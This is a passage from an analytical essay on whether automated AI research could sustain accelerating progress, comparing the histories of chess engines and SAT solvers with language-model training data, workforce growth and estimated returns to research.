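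Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by running experiments at several sizes and comparing the trends. Gundlach and colleagues used only tiny models to measure an advantage for Transformers that grew with scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips may therefore still find methods that need scale, although a company would need larger training runs to get the full benefit.

### Training data and the size of the workforce

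Language models also depend on data in a way that solvers do not. SAT and integer programming solvers need test problems but no training data, while chess and Go programs can create their own by playing games. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains much of what researchers have counted as better algorithms. The experiment by Patel and Han supports this at small scale. At 10^19 operations, data from 2025 made training 12 times as efficient as data from 2019, while the newer training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the two changes made training about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

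Their result has two opposite implications for automated research. Careful selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far, and the public collections are mostly different selections from the same web pages. But Patel and Han pass on an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could improve data by trial and error. Automated researchers could train many small models on different selections and keep the selections that work. The gains might be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text.

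Teaching AI systems to do other jobs may require new real-world data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it. The history of chess engines and SAT solvers offers little evidence either way.

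The workforces also differ. Stockfish has only a few hundred developers. Leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff every year between 2022 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, and an automated workforce could grow even faster. No solver or engine history includes an increase that large, so using their returns to predict its effect means extrapolating far beyond the data.

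The choice of fields may bias the comparison in either direction. Grace suspected that people study algorithms that have improved unusually fast. A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that chess must have improved slowly and steadily to have such a long and consistent record, while other problems go from impossible to easy after a single paper.

### The strongest case on each side

Those who expect rapid progress can point out that some of the largest gains in these fields needed little computing. Coulom tuned the first version of Crazy Stone with a few days of processor time, and a doctoral student's experiments revived Gomory's cuts. Stockfish needs enormous tests only because its remaining gains are tiny, so a younger field with larger gains to find would need smaller ones. Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better than people do. When language models wrote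 specialised SAT solvers, about a third of the improvement came before any outside test results.

Sceptics can reply that the discoveries that took little compute were rare and that people often overlooked them for years. Most progress in mature programs came from many small changes, and Stockfish's high rejection rate suggests that experts often could not tell in advance which changes would work. The language models that wrote SAT solvers applied known algorithms rather than inventing new ones. Hardware also improved throughout these histories, so nobody has observed decades of progress with fixed development compute. The discoveries show that large jumps are possible with little compute, but not that such jumps can come often enough to sustain an acceleration.

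Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI research is to that point. They estimate that training efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return to research of about 1. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With a return of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubled research effort, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point.

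The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's staff reported that its AI made them about four times as productive in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8, and got about 9 percent per point. They consider the reported gain too high. Human work is also only part of research, so quadrupling people's productivity less than quadruples total research effort.

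But the conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that training efficiency, including later stages of training, improves tenfold a year. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent from the staff survey. They attribute an estimate of 2.5 times a year for large runs to Gundlach's team, and at that rate the threshold is about 18 percent.

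Better measurements of AI research would narrow this range more than more chess matches would. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute research teams get, which would show how well each can replace the other. AI agents could supply the extra labour at lower cost. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
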